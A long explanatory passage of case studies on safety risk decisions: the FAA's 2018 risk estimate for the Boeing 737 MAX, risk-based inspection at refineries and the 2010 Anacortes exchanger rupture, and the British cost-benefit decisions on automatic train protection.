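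Ali Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official, told committee staff that the directive was an interim measure and that the redesign had started right after the accident. He said that relying on one sensor did not worry him because the cockpit is designed with the expectation that pilots will step in, and that "pilots are part of the system". He was not familiar with the details of the analysis but believed that officials had used the process correctly. In February 2019 he and his colleagues described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off".

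Relying on pilots is normal, since a trained crew can safely handle many airliner faults. The weak point was the 1 in 100 figure.

### How often crews would fail

FAA guidance assumes that pilots recognize and react to a runaway tail within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation, and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test, so the FAA's engineers probably could not have used the result.

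One slow response in a simulator does not establish a failure rate, but there were other reasons to doubt the figure. A false sensor reading also set off other warnings, and Good Morning America reported that the pilots in both crashes faced a barrage of alarms. The sensor failure was therefore a common-cause failure, because it both triggered MCAS and made it harder for the crew, the only backup, to work out what was happening. Pilots who handle a runaway tail well in training, when they expect it, may do much worse in those conditions.

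Two crews had also faced the fault in service by then. The first landed the Lion Air plane safely, and the second crashed it the next day. If only 1 crew in 100 failed, the chance of losing at least one plane in two such flights would be about 2 percent. Two flights are a tiny sample, the FAA was studying the problem because one of them had crashed, and the directive should have improved the odds for later crews. Still, this record fits a much higher failure rate better than 1 in 100.

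The 2025 handbook has analysts check for this kind of error by applying their estimate to past flying and comparing the result with what happened. Before the Lion Air crash, Boeing had delivered about 240 MAX planes over 17 months, so the fleet had flown at most 340 plane-years. The December estimate would have predicted no more than 0.035 crashes in that time, but there had been one. Either sensors failed more often than the engineers assumed, or crews handled the failures less well.

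The formula multiplies its inputs, so any error in the pilot figure changes the result by the same proportion. The table repeats the calculation with higher failure rates and keeps the other inputs the same.

| Crews that fail to respond | Crashes over the fleet's life | Chance of a crash before July 2019 | Expected deaths before July 2019 | Individual risk per 100 million flight hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
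| 1 in 100 | 15 | 2% | 4.7 | 3 |
| 1 in 10 | 150 | 22% | 47 | 30 |
| 1 in 4 | 375 | 46% | 117 | 76 |
| 1 in 2 | 750 | 70% | 235 | 152 |

At 1 in 10, the fleet would have exceeded the guideline of one expected death within a week, and the individual risk would have been three times the level that calls for a mandatory fix. At 1 in 2, the individual risk would have been above the handbook's threshold for considering urgent action.

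However, individual risk would never have reached 1,000 per 100 million flight hours, the level at which passenger service should stop. The sensors failed so rarely that the risk would have been only about 300 even if every crew had failed. A strong case for grounding the MAX could have been based only on the guideline on expected deaths, and that calculation depended on how the pilots responded.

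Whether grounding was worth its cost depends on the same assumption about how many crews would fail. Suppose a grounded plane costs its airline $20,000 a day. Keeping 400 planes on the ground for seven months would then cost about $1.7 billion. If 1 crew in 100 failed, the cost per death averted would be about $360 million. If half of them failed, it would be about $7 million, less than the roughly $10 million at which the US Department of Transportation then valued a death averted. Grounding would break even if a little over one crew in three failed.

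The FAA also had options between a reminder and a grounding. For example, it could have required every MAX pilot to practice the failure in a simulator before flying again. That would have cost far less than a seven-month grounding and improved the weakest part of the estimate.

### The second crash and the grounding

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAX planes, bringing the worldwide fleet to 387. Each new plane added to the total risk even though the risk per flight stayed the same. By the FAA's figures, the chance of a second crash between October 29 and March 10 was only about 1 in 85.

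Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff from Addis Ababa. The FAA at first issued a notice supporting continued flights. According to Airliner Watch (2023), some FAA engineers recommended a grounding because the two accidents looked alike, but officials in Washington and Seattle wanted more detailed data. One engineer's draft analysis put the risk at 13 times the FAA's guideline. The engineer never finished the draft because detailed flight data were lacking, and managers did not review it. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the crash, later than any other aviation authority.

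The Department of Transportation's Inspector General reviewed these events in 2023. Press accounts of the review agree on the sequence of events and differ mainly in how they describe it. FLYING's *FAA Overruled Engineers on Boeing 737 Max Grounding, DOT Watchdog Says* reports that officials overruled their staff. AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* reports that the FAA was waiting for data and did not override an internal recommendation. HSToday adds that the Inspector General found the agency's steps consistent with its own process.

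If half of crews failed to respond, flying 387 planes during the three-day wait would cause an expected 3.2 deaths, more than the entire guideline of 3. The FAA wanted strong evidence that the accidents were connected before it acted, whereas NASA treated uncertainty about Starliner's thrusters as a reason not to use the capsule.

### The inquiries

In their report on an 18-month investigation, the House committee's Democratic staff blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, secrecy by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee also noted that Boeing and the FAA had both reviewed MCAS after the first crash and found no violation of the rules. In December 2018 Boeing told the FAA that its main failure analysis had not examined a false reading from a single sensor. Boeing's engineers had finished that analysis before they redesigned MCAS and did not repeat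 it afterward.

The committee could not establish which senior officials had seen the December estimate, because the FAA would not say and would not hand over its internal messages about the analysis. Outsiders could see the estimate but not how much weight the managers had given it. The same was true at Davis-Besse, where the NRC lacked notes of its decision.

In late 2020, Congress ordered an independent review of the fleet method as part of an aircraft certification law. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found that FAA guidance did not explain how uncertainty in the results should affect decisions. The panel wanted analysts to report a range as well as a best estimate, and to model the chain of events leading to a crash more systematically. It also found that FAA orders on risk analysis seemed to conflict. For the MAX, the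 Seattle board would have seen from a range that the expected deaths before July could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to more than 100.

The FAA declined to discuss the December 2018 analysis with the panel, according to The Columbian. The panel could therefore criticize the method in detail but not how the FAA had applied it to the MAX. In 2023 the Inspector General's review made a related finding, that the FAA lacked quantifiable data on human factors. Without such data, an engineer has little basis for choosing between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10.

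### Changes to the plane, the law and the method

The most direct remedy was to make the plane less dependent on its pilots. Matthew Kiefer, a member of an independent board that reviewed the redesign, told Congress that the new software compares both sensors and disables the automatic system if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It also limits how far the system can push the nose down, cross-checks the flight computers' commands and takes account of the pilot's corrections.

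The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020. Its directive requires new software, revised crew procedures, rerouted wiring, a sensor test and a check flight for each plane (FAA, 2022). The Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

Other bodies wanted new standards for all aircraft. A panel of international regulators, JATR (2019), recommended that the FAA reconsider how much time it assumes pilots need to identify and respond to problems. The US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board, asked in *NTSB Safety Recommendations Report Arising from the Boeing 737 MAX-8 Fatal Accidents* for safety assessments that consider the combined effect of all the alerts a crew might face. In 2024 the FAA's rule *System Safety Assessments* tightened and standardized the assessments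 that manufacturers must make of systems such as flight controls. The rule covers design before certification and does not tell the FAA when to ground a plane.

The FAA published its draft revision of the fleet method in March 2025, according to MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025). The draft recommends repeating the calculation with high and low values for uncertain inputs, including human reliability. It says this is especially important when the possible consequences are severe or the result is above two-thirds of a guideline. An analyst who did this in 2018 would have produced something like the table above.

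The draft calls for a written statement of confidence, but not for the full calculation of uncertainty that the National Academies requested. It also tells engineers not to choose deliberately pessimistic values, since false alarms would draw resources away from real problems. That is reasonable for an agency ranking hundreds of minor faults. But after an unexplained crash, the NRC's practice of making conservative assumptions where information is missing would be safer, because the FAA can lift a grounding if the fear proves unfounded.

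### Recent decisions on continued flight

A later case suggests that the FAA now acts sooner when it lacks an explanation. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737-9 MAX over Portland, Oregon, but nobody died. The FAA grounded the affected planes within hours, before it knew how many others had the same defect. Airlines had to inspect each of the 171 aircraft before flying it again.

On November 4, 2025, a UPS MD-11 cargo plane crashed while taking off from Louisville, Kentucky, after its left engine and the engine's mount broke off. Four days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive barring MD-11s from flying until their operators had inspected them and corrected any problems. Investigators did not yet know why the mount had failed. This decision was easier than the one about the MAX, because only cargo airlines still flew the MD-11 and the two largest operators, UPS and FedEx, had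 already grounded theirs. The FAA also had little reason to count on the pilots, because a crew has far less chance of saving a plane that loses an engine and its mount during takeoff.

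## Refinery inspection: deciding which equipment to check first

A refinery has thousands of pipes, tanks and vessels that wear out in different ways, and its owner cannot open them all each year. Many owners choose which to open using risk-based inspection, which ranks equipment by how likely each item is to leak and how much harm a leak would do. The method is meant to guide engineers' judgment, even though it is called "risk-based" rather than "risk-informed". The calculated risk can still nearly determine the schedule by itself.

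In April 2010 a heat exchanger burst at the Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington, and killed seven workers. Four reviews over the previous 20 years had missed the danger, and nobody had ever inspected the exchanger for the kind of damage that destroyed it.

### The ranking formula

According to *Sunsetting API RP 581 Risk-Based Inspection Semi-Quantitative Methodology* (Kaley, 2025), refineries set inspection intervals only by the condition of the equipment until the early 1990s. A thinning water pipe could therefore be inspected as often as a thinning pipe full of hot fuel. In 1993, a year after the federal government adopted a rule on process safety, the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, started a project with refining companies to account for the consequences of a failure. The group thought the computers of the time could not handle a full calculation,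 so it used simplified estimates.

API now publishes the method as two recommended practices, 580 for the principles and 581 for the calculations. The method spread quickly. HSE's *Risk Based Inspection* (2002) surveyed about 50 British organizations in 1999 and found that roughly half planned inspections by risk, though their systems varied widely.

A failure, in this method, is any loss of containment. Cenosco's *RBI 581 Overview*, a software company's manual, gives the calculation, which amounts to

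chance of failure per year = generic failure frequency × damage factor × management factor

risk = chance of failure × consequence.

The generic failure frequency is a typical failure rate for each type of equipment across the industry, covering four sizes of hole from a small leak to a rupture. The damage factor adjusts this rate for the damage that analysts expect in a particular item, given its steel, contents and temperature, and it rises as the item ages. The management factor reflects how well the site looks after its equipment. It is the same for every item on the site, so it affects the calculated risks but not their order.

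Analysts express the consequence either as the area that a fire, explosion or toxic cloud would affect or as a financial loss. The two measures can rank equipment differently, because a leak that stops production for a month may be very expensive without endangering anyone. The method is practical for thousands of items because it uses a few multiplications instead of the event trees and fault trees in a full probabilistic risk assessment.

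The owner sets a risk target, and engineers schedule each item's inspection for when they expect its rising risk to reach that target. API's *Risk-Based Inspection Methodology* (2016) notes that inspection reduces uncertainty about an item's condition but does not make the item safer. If the item is sound, analysts can lower its damage factor. If it is damaged, the owner still has to repair it, replace it or run it more gently.

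### An example with three items

Suppose a refinery inspects a pipe, a heat exchanger and a storage tank every four years, at $100,000 per inspection. All three have a generic failure frequency of 3 in 100,000 a year, and the management factor is 1. The owner wants to keep the risk from each item at or below $30,000 a year.

The pipe accounts for 95 percent of the total risk and is the only item above the target. The owner decides to inspect it every two years and replace worn sections, which keeps its damage factor at 50 instead of 200. The crew now inspects the exchanger and the tank only every ten years, and their damage factors double because analysts know less about their condition.

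| | Pipe | Heat exchanger | Tank | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage factor at first | 200 | 5 | 20 | |
| Chance of failure per year | 0.6% | 0.015% | 0.06% | |
| Cost of a failure | $20 million | $40 million | $1 million | |
| Risk per year | $120,000 | $6,000 | $600 | $126,600 |
| Risk per year, new schedule | $30,000 | $12,000 | $1,200 | $43,200 |
| Inspection cost per year | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | $75,000 |
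| Inspection cost per year, new schedule | $50,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $70,000 |

The new schedule saves only $5,000 a year on inspections, but it cuts the expected loss by $83,400 a year. The owner saves money overall if the pipe repairs cost less than $88,400 a year.

The saving depends on the exchanger's low damage factor. If hidden damage made the true factor 2,000, the exchanger would have a 6 percent chance of failing each year and a risk of $2.4 million, 20 times that of the pipe. It would also have a 46 percent chance of failing before its next inspection in ten years.

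### The Anacortes heat exchanger

Shell built the unit at Anacortes in the early 1970s and sold the refinery to Tesoro in 1998. The unit removed sulfur from naphtha, a light liquid that refiners turn into gasoline, by mixing it with hydrogen at high temperature. Two parallel banks of three heat exchangers used the hot fluid leaving the reactor to warm the fluid going in. Deposits built up inside the exchangers, so crews cleaned each bank after about six months of running. The other bank stayed in operation so that the whole unit didn't have to shut down.

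The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) reconstructed the accident in *Catastrophic Rupture of Heat Exchanger* (2014). At 12:30 a.m. on April 2, 2010, seven workers were putting a clean bank of heat exchangers back into service when an exchanger in the running bank split along its welds. Hydrogen and naphtha at more than 500 degrees Fahrenheit escaped and caught fire.

High-temperature hydrogen attack had weakened the exchanger. At high temperature and pressure, hydrogen atoms pass into steel and react with its carbon to form methane. Methane molecules are too large to escape, so pressure builds inside the metal and opens tiny fissures, which join into cracks. The matching exchanger in the other bank survived, but one crack in it ran more than halfway around the shell and more than a third of the way through the wall.

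The damage was all near welds, which the manufacturer had not reheated afterwards. Reheating relieves stress in the steel and makes it somewhat more resistant to hydrogen attack. Tesoro's own *Anacortes NHT Investigation Report* (2011) also lists the untreated carbon steel and the failure to detect hydrogen attack among the contributing factors.

### Design figures and the Nelson curve

Engineers predict hydrogen attack with the Nelson curves, which API publishes in its Recommended Practice 941. Each curve plots temperature against hydrogen partial pressure (the share of the total pressure that comes from hydrogen) for one type of steel. Engineers treated conditions below the curve as safe. George Nelson drew the first curves in 1949 from companies' reports of where damage had and had not occurred, and nobody found the original data after his death.

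The reviewers at Anacortes placed the exchangers below the curve for carbon steel, relying mainly on the design conditions of 504 degrees and 291 pounds per square inch of hydrogen. There were no thermometers between the exchangers, and deposits could make them run hotter than designed. The refinery's procedure required accurate measurements only for equipment within 25 degrees or 25 pounds per square inch of the curve, but staff could not know that an exchanger was that close without measuring it first.

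The reviewers also mistakenly thought that stainless steel, which resists hydrogen attack, lined the whole shell of each exchanger. It lined only the hottest of the four sections.

The CSB had to estimate the real conditions with a computer model. The CSB found that the hottest section had sometimes operated above the curve, which under Tesoro's procedures should have led to an inspection for hydrogen attack. The lining had apparently protected that section, but the sections that cracked had operated below the curve, in one place by as much as 120 degrees.

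Accurate temperatures would therefore have helped only by prompting an inspection, during which inspectors might have noticed the damage at the weld next to the lined section. Anyone who compared the cracked sections with the curve would still have judged them safe.

The figure of 120 degrees is uncertain because the CSB's model relies on assumptions about where deposits had formed. Even without that figure, there is evidence against the carbon steel curve. The CSB learned of at least eight refinery incidents in which hydrogen attack had reportedly occurred below the curve, at companies including ExxonMobil, Valero and Shell. API had also written in 2008, in its technical background to practice 941, that nobody should expect a simple boundary between safe and unsafe conditions.

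### Where the error entered the ranking

In risk-based inspection, a wrong temperature or an unsafe curve distorts the damage factor. The CSB tested this after the accident by entering the design conditions and 38 years of service into the hydrogen formula in practice 581. The result was 4.53, exactly the minimum for "low" susceptibility. Unlike the Nelson curve, this formula accounts for the steel's time in service, but it still depends on the temperature and pressure the analyst enters. A good management factor or an accurate generic failure frequency could not have corrected the result.

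The estimate of consequences was also too low. In 1996 a Shell team considered hydrogen attack in these exchangers and rated the consequences "low to medium", a category that covered property damage of up to $2 million and some recordable injuries. If each death is valued at $10 million, the seven deaths alone amount to $70 million, 35 times the category's $2 million limit on property damage.

Shell's team listed the refinery's inspection program as a protection against hydrogen attack, although nobody had inspected the exchangers for that damage. For years, the refinery's hazard reviews used a standard assumption that corrosion leaks were "not credible" in equipment covered by the inspection program. The hazard analysts relied on the inspectors to prevent such failures, and the inspectors relied on damage reviews that had identified no need to check for them. Tesoro dropped its list of standard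 assumptions in 2012.

Washington State's safety agency did not catch the mistake either. It audited the unit in March 2009 with particular attention to the exchanger that later burst, but found no violation there that it could cite. The agency had four specialists, only one with a technical background, for nearly 270 hazardous sites.

### Leaks at start-up

Tesoro's procedure called for one outside operator to restart a bank of exchangers. Seven people were there on the night of the accident, partly because the large hand-operated valves were hard to work and partly because the exchangers often leaked while they warmed up.

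Workers had reported such leaks since at least 1997, and some had led to fires. The leaks usually stopped once the metal was hot, so crews kept going and used steam hoses to control them. During a start-up in March 2009, all three exchangers in a bank leaked in steady streams, but the crew did not sound the refinery alarm or shut down the unit. Tesoro fitted new gaskets that August and regarded the next start-up, which had no leaks, as a success. It also approved two more steam stations without a formal hazard review. The crew reported two more leaks on the night of the accident.

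The leaks help explain why the rupture killed so many people, although they did not cause it. An analyst calculating the consequences from the written procedure would have counted one person near the exchangers.

Tesoro has since replaced the two banks with a single bank that is made of more resistant steel and has more instruments. The company now has to shut down the whole unit to clean the bank, which reduces production, but workers no longer have to restart one bank next to another that is running.

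### The CSB's recommendations and API's replies

The CSB wanted refineries to rely less on inspection and more on better steel. Steels with more chromium largely avoid hydrogen attack, whereas inspectors can easily miss it in its early stages, and few have the skill to find it. If a vessel has a 1 in 10 chance of being damaged and an inspection detects only half of such cases, a clean result lowers the chance of damage only to 1 in 19.

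In May 2014 the CSB asked API to make three changes to practices 941 and 581: replace advice with minimum requirements, ban carbon steel above 400 degrees and 50 pounds per square inch of hydrogen, and require verification of actual operating conditions. It also asked that practice 941 require safer materials wherever feasible.

API revised practice 941 in February 2016 and added a separate, lower curve for carbon steel with untreated welds. According to the CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* of July 2016, some of the damage at Anacortes had occurred below even the new curve. API replied that the industry keeps a margin of 50 degrees below the curves. The CSB answered that practice 941 did not specify this margin, which applied to the design of new equipment, whereas older equipment is at greater risk. It rated API's response unacceptable.

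That April, API also published a new edition of practice 581. It replaced the hydrogen calculation with what the trade journal Inspectioneering (2016) called a "high-level screening process". Analysts now need data on the material, temperature and hydrogen pressure, and must rate carbon steel as highly susceptible if it operates above 350 degrees and at a hydrogen pressure above 50 pounds per square inch.

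In October 2016 the CSB accepted that this met its request on operating conditions, but rated the overall response unacceptable. The new edition still set no minimum requirements to prevent hydrogen attack, and it explicitly did not prescribe material changes.

The new screening rule would probably have made a difference at Anacortes, although the CSB was right that a high rating does not oblige an owner to replace anything. Even on the design figures of 504 degrees and 291 pounds per square inch, the exchangers would have rated as highly susceptible. The simple rule does better here than the more complex formula because it leaves a wide margin for wrong inputs.

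Later research has accounted for service time in the Nelson curves. In *Reassessing Equipment in High-Temperature Hydrogen Service Using the New Time-Dependent Nelson Curves*, Nate Sutton writes that the 2016 curve corresponds to about 20 years of service for carbon steel with untreated welds. Equipment in service for longer may be at risk even below the curve, and the Anacortes exchangers had run for 38 years. Sutton expects the next edition of practice 941 to give curves only for designing new equipment, with a separate standard for assessing old equipment.

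### Evidence on leaks and cost

Kaley, who works for the reliability company Pinnacle and has long been involved in the method, writes that it has greatly reduced leaks over 30 years and has often cut inspection costs. The account is informed, but it gives no leak counts or cost figures. Refineries also adopted the method while putting the 1992 federal safety rule into effect, so the rule may explain some of the improvement. Comparing leak rates at similar plants that did and did not use the method would be a better test, but the variety of systems in the British survey suggests that this would be difficult.

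Kaley acknowledges that unexpected leaks continue and wants API to replace the calculation in practice 581 with a fully quantitative one that uses modern data and computing. The 2016 edition called its procedures "quantitative", but API's *Risk-Based Inspection Methodology* (2025) calls them "semiquantitative". Greater precision would be useful for ranking ordinary corrosion, but it would not have helped at Anacortes unless someone had also measured the temperatures and corrected the curve.

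Clarke (2016), an engineer for an insurer, is most concerned in *The Pitfalls of Risk Based Inspection* about companies that adopt the method to save money, because it may increase inspection at first if they apply it properly. Low oil prices and aging plants make companies more tempted to use it this way. Clarke considers it a mistake not to have inspected the Anacortes exchanger when it was operating so close to the curve, but acknowledges that this is easier to see in hindsight.

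Clarke also examines a pipe that ruptured at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, in August 2012. Sulfur compounds had thinned the steel. Six employees had minor injuries, and about 15,000 people sought medical treatment after the fire that followed. Unlike the reviewers at Anacortes, Chevron's specialists knew about the hazard and had recommended several times inspecting the whole line or replacing it. Managers left the work out of planned shutdowns and kept no record of who had decided this or why. Staff had also lowered the thickness at which a pipe triggers an alert, without proper technical review.

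### The dispute over tolerance criteria

Refinery risk targets are fixed limits, which the process industries call risk tolerance criteria. Zhen and Vinnem (2025), in *Ninth Lesson*, criticize decisions made by applying these criteria mechanically. They prefer a full risk-informed process that ends with managers' judgment. They describe how the focus in Norway's offshore oil industry shifted from reducing risk to maximizing profit, and they raise the possibility that regulators, rather than companies, should define justifiable criteria.

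The criticism applies to risk-based inspection in two ways. An item just below the target can go uninspected even if a cheap check would remove most of the doubt about it. An owner who wants to spend less can also raise the target, and the calculation will not show that this was a bad idea. A target set by a regulator would prevent the second problem but not the first.

Fixed targets also have advantages, because managers cannot discuss each of several thousand pipes, and a target makes it harder to postpone an inspection unnoticed. At Richmond, managers used their discretion to put off work that the specialists wanted, so more room for judgment would not have helped. At Anacortes, a firm rule on materials would have protected the workers better than either a target or a discussion.

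Wrong temperatures were a bigger problem at Anacortes than the risk target, because managers would have relied on them however long they discussed the exchangers. A sensible compromise is to let a high risk score trigger an inspection automatically. When a failure could kill people, a low score would justify skipping an inspection only after engineers had confirmed the operating conditions and the possible kinds of damage. Under this rule, Tesoro would have had to measure the temperature of its exchangers before leaving them uninspected.

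## British railways: how much to pay for automatic braking

British railway managers compare the cost of a safety measure with an official price for preventing a death. In March 1995 the government used such a comparison when it decided not to fit automatic train protection (ATP) across the national network. ATP brakes a train if its driver passes a red signal or goes too fast. Over the next five years, two crashes of the kind that ATP prevents killed 38 people.

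### The legal duty

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires British employers to keep people safe "so far as is reasonably practicable". The main interpretation of that phrase comes from Edwards v National Coal Board, a 1949 case about a miner's death. The Court of Appeal had to decide whether the mine's owner should have secured the roof and sides of a roadway. Lord Asquith said the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave the risk alone only if these are in "gross disproportion" to it. The workplace regulator, HSE, still uses this definition in *ALARP "at a glance"*, its guide to keeping risks "as low as reasonably practicable".

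The courts have given little guidance on how large the disproportion must be. *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013) describes a rule of thumb from the railway inspectors. If each person's risk is low, a company should accept costs of up to one or two times the benefits, or about three times if an accident could also have wider social consequences. If each person's risk is high, the multiple is between three and ten.

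Evans (2013), in *The economics of railway safety*, argues that the word "gross" is no longer needed. In 1949 there was no official value for a life, and the only figure available was the £984 the miner's widow received, about £27,000 in 2009 money. The official value in 2009 was about 60 times that, so an employer who uses it already gives safety far more weight than the court could have. A House of Lords judgment in 1954 also dropped the word and asked only whether the cost was disproportionate. The rail regulator, now called the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), has replied that Parliament would have used different wording in 1974 if it had wanted a different test.

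Evans's history is convincing, but a modest multiple is still useful, because passengers carry the risk and estimates of rare crashes are often wrong.

### Pricing a prevented death

The value of preventing a fatality is the sum the government considers worth spending to prevent one death. Economists derive it from what people would pay to make themselves slightly safer. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay £20 to cut their risk of dying that year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay £2 million for a reduction in risk that prevents one death on average, so the value is £2 million.

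Until 1988 the Department of Transport based the value it placed on preventing a death mainly on the output that the victim would have produced. In a 1982 survey of what people would pay for safety, the median answers pointed to about £800,000 and the averages were much higher. The department nevertheless adopted £500,000. Its reviewer had recommended that figure mainly because a higher one would have made faster journeys look less important relative to safety. The survey's answers were also hard to trust, since over a third of the people who were willing to pay anything offered the same sum for two quite different reductions in risk.

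In 1997 researchers tried a less direct method with 167 people. They asked what each person would pay to avoid an injury that meant two weeks in the hospital and 18 months of recovery, and what compensation each would want for suffering it. They then asked how much risk of death each would accept in a treatment that avoided the injury. Someone who values avoiding the injury at £10,000, and would accept a 1 percent risk of death to avoid it, implicitly values preventing one death at £10,000 divided by 0.01, or £1 million.

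The answers varied so widely that the researchers considered anything from £750,000 to £1.25 million consistent with them. The government chose the midpoint and has since raised it with inflation and average income. The value reached £1.59 million in 2009, and by the same rule it is between £2 million and £3 million today. The Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), which advises the industry, updated the railway's figure around the start of 2026, according to its *Risk and Safety Intelligence Updates*. As late as 2013 the value still rested on the 167 interviews, so it is a reasonable convention rather than a precise measurement.

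### The 1995 decision

In December 1988 three trains collided near Clapham Junction in south London, killing 35 people. Automatic train protection (ATP) would not have prevented the crash, because a wiring fault had stopped a signal from showing red (ORR, 2025). But the disaster, and a fatal crash at Purley the following March, led the industry and the government to consider ATP. According to *Evaluating train protection systems* (Riddington, Beck and Cowie, 2004), Anthony Hidden, who led the Clapham inquiry, wanted it on a large part of the network within five years, with priority for the busiest lines.

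British Rail, the state operator, planned to install automatic braking nationally and began two large pilots. By 1994 the equipment worked, but it was clearly poor value for money. In Evans's reconstruction from official documents, a national system would cost £482 million and prevent £57 million of harm over 20 years. Deaths and injuries accounted for £25 million of that harm, and damage and disruption for the rest.

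Evans valued each death averted at £784,000, so the £25 million corresponds to about 32 deaths, with injuries counted as fractions of a death. After subtracting the savings on damage and disruption, the cost per death averted was about £14 million, or 18 times the official value. British Rail had a higher value, £2 million, for accidents that threatened many people who had little control over the danger. Even at that value, the benefits would have been about a fifth of the cost.

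Brian Mawhinney, the transport secretary, announced the decision on March 30, 1995. Hansard (1995), the official record of Parliament, gives the reasons. The accidents ATP would have prevented caused about 3 percent of railway deaths and injuries, not counting trespassers and suicides. The Health and Safety Commission had advised that other safety measures would probably save more lives for the money.

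The pilot schemes on the Chiltern and Great Western lines stayed in service, and Mawhinney accepted advice to make ATP or something similar standard on new high-speed lines. The railway would also look for parts of the existing network where protection was worth its cost, and continue work on cheaper devices.

### A cheaper system and two crashes

One of those devices became the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS). It stops a train that passes a red signal and, according to Brightmine's *The future for UK train protection systems*, also has a speed trap before the signal. Unlike ATP, it does not monitor a train's speed continuously, and it works only where there is equipment beside the track.

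Railtrack, which took over the tracks when the government privatized British Rail, estimated that TPWS would prevent about 65 percent of the accidents caused by trains passing red signals, at about 20 percent of ATP's cost. Railway Gazette put the expected cost of TPWS at around £950,000 per death averted, the value Railtrack ordinarily used at the time.

In September 1997 an express passed a red signal at Southall in west London and hit a freight train, killing seven people. The express was running on one of the pilot lines and carried ATP, but the equipment was switched off.

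On August 10, 1999, the government presented safety regulations to Parliament. According to Hansard (2002), the regulations required Automatic Train Protection (ATP) where reasonably practicable, and otherwise the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), on all trains and the whole network by the end of 2003. Eight weeks later, a Thames Trains commuter train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove, near Paddington station, and struck a Great Western express almost head-on. Both drivers and 29 passengers died. The route had ATP, but Thames Trains had decided in 1998 not to fit it to its trains. Railway Gazette reported that Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, judged that decision "reasonable".

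The legal deadline was therefore set before Ladbroke Grove, the worse of the two crashes, but that crash greatly increased the pressure to go further. In March 2001 a joint inquiry by Cullen and John Uff, who had investigated Southall, supported TPWS as an interim measure. It also called for full ATP by 2008 on every route where trains exceed 160 kilometers an hour, according to Railway Gazette's *Law may impose ETCS in Britain*.

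The industry answered in April 2002 that, with TPWS already in place, an enhanced scheme on the inquiry's timetable would cost £75 million per life saved. It also predicted that the faster timetable would cause more deaths overall by pushing passengers onto the roads. The government accepted the argument for waiting. According to HSE's *Train Protection*, independent reviewers agreed that the inquiry's timetable was unsuitable but found many weaknesses in the industry's economic analysis.

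### What each system cost

Engineers finished installing TPWS in 2003. The table compares Evans's figures for it with those for the national ATP system.

| | ATP, as proposed | TPWS, as installed |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | £482 million | £550 million |
| Savings on damage and disruption | £32 million | £40 million |
| Deaths averted over 20 years | 32 | 47 |
| Cost per death averted | £14 million | £11 million |
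| Official value per death in the calculation | £0.78 million | £1.25 million |
| Benefit for each £1 spent | 12p | 18p |
| Share of ATP-preventable risk removed | Nearly all | 60 to 80 percent |

The range in the last row comes from a forecast and a later estimate. In 2002 the industry expected TPWS to remove over 80 percent of the risk that ATP would have removed. RSSB's *Train Protection Strategy* (2024) puts the reduction at 60 percent.

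The comparison favors TPWS, because Evans discounted ATP's future benefits at 8 percent a year but not those of TPWS. If ATP's benefits were spread evenly over the 20 years and not discounted, they would roughly double. Assuming that most of the cost fell at the start, ATP would then cost about £6 million per death averted. But Evans thinks that British Rail's cost estimate for ATP was too low. Such estimates can be far off, as Railtrack's was for TPWS. Railtrack expected TPWS to cost a fifth as much as ATP, but it ended up costing about as much as British Rail had estimated for ATP.

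By the ordinary test, TPWS was therefore also poor value. At the higher value of £3.46 million, which according to Hansard (2002) the industry used for accidents with many deaths, TPWS still cost about 2.7 times its benefits, just within the inspectors' multiple of three. But the higher value and the multiple both allow for concern about large accidents, so using them together counts that concern twice. Parliament made TPWS compulsory, so its installation did not depend on settling this question.

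### Crashes with many deaths

The case for the 1995 decision is that the money could have averted more deaths elsewhere. If other safety measures were available at the official value, spending the £450 million net cost of ATP on them would have averted about 570 deaths instead of 32. Even after Ladbroke Grove, Evans told BBC News (1999) that the decision had been correct. The argument is sound but incomplete, because the government did not set aside the money for other safety measures, and part of the real alternative was lower subsidies or fares.

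Riddington and colleagues objected that British Rail had left the worst crashes out of its calculation. In its 1994 report, British Rail noted that no ATP-preventable accident had killed more than seven people, the number who died at Paisley in 1979. It thought a crash ten times as deadly was easy to imagine, but saw no ready way to quantify it. The Ladbroke Grove crash killed more than four times as many people as the Paisley crash.

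The omission was a flaw, but correcting it would not have changed the national result. If ATP would also have prevented a crash as deadly as Ladbroke Grove every ten years, the benefits would rise from £57 million to about £81 million at the ordinary value of preventing a death, which is still only a sixth of the cost.

The case for ATP was stronger on the busiest routes. Riddington and colleagues simulated 25 years of accidents on the line between Paddington and Didcot, which passes through both crash sites, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. They drew the severity of each accident from a distribution based on 480 past accidents, most of which had caused few or no serious injuries, though one had caused the equivalent of more than 25 deaths.

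On their preferred assumptions, ATP's benefits exceeded its costs in 48 percent of the runs. The average result was a gain of £10.8 million, and the median was a loss of £0.6 million. A traditional appraisal uses the average, so it would have favored ATP on these assumptions, although they took the median to be the answer such an appraisal would give.

The simulation usefully shows the spread of outcomes, but the results depended mostly on the assumptions. The preferred case valued preventing a death at £2.5 million and discounted future benefits at 3 percent a year. With £1 million per death, an 8 percent discount rate and less favorable assumptions about traffic and red-signal incidents, the benefits exceeded the costs in only 10 percent of runs. British Rail commonly used 8 percent for its investments at the time, but Evans agrees that analysts would now use a lower rate.

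### Whether large accidents deserve a higher price

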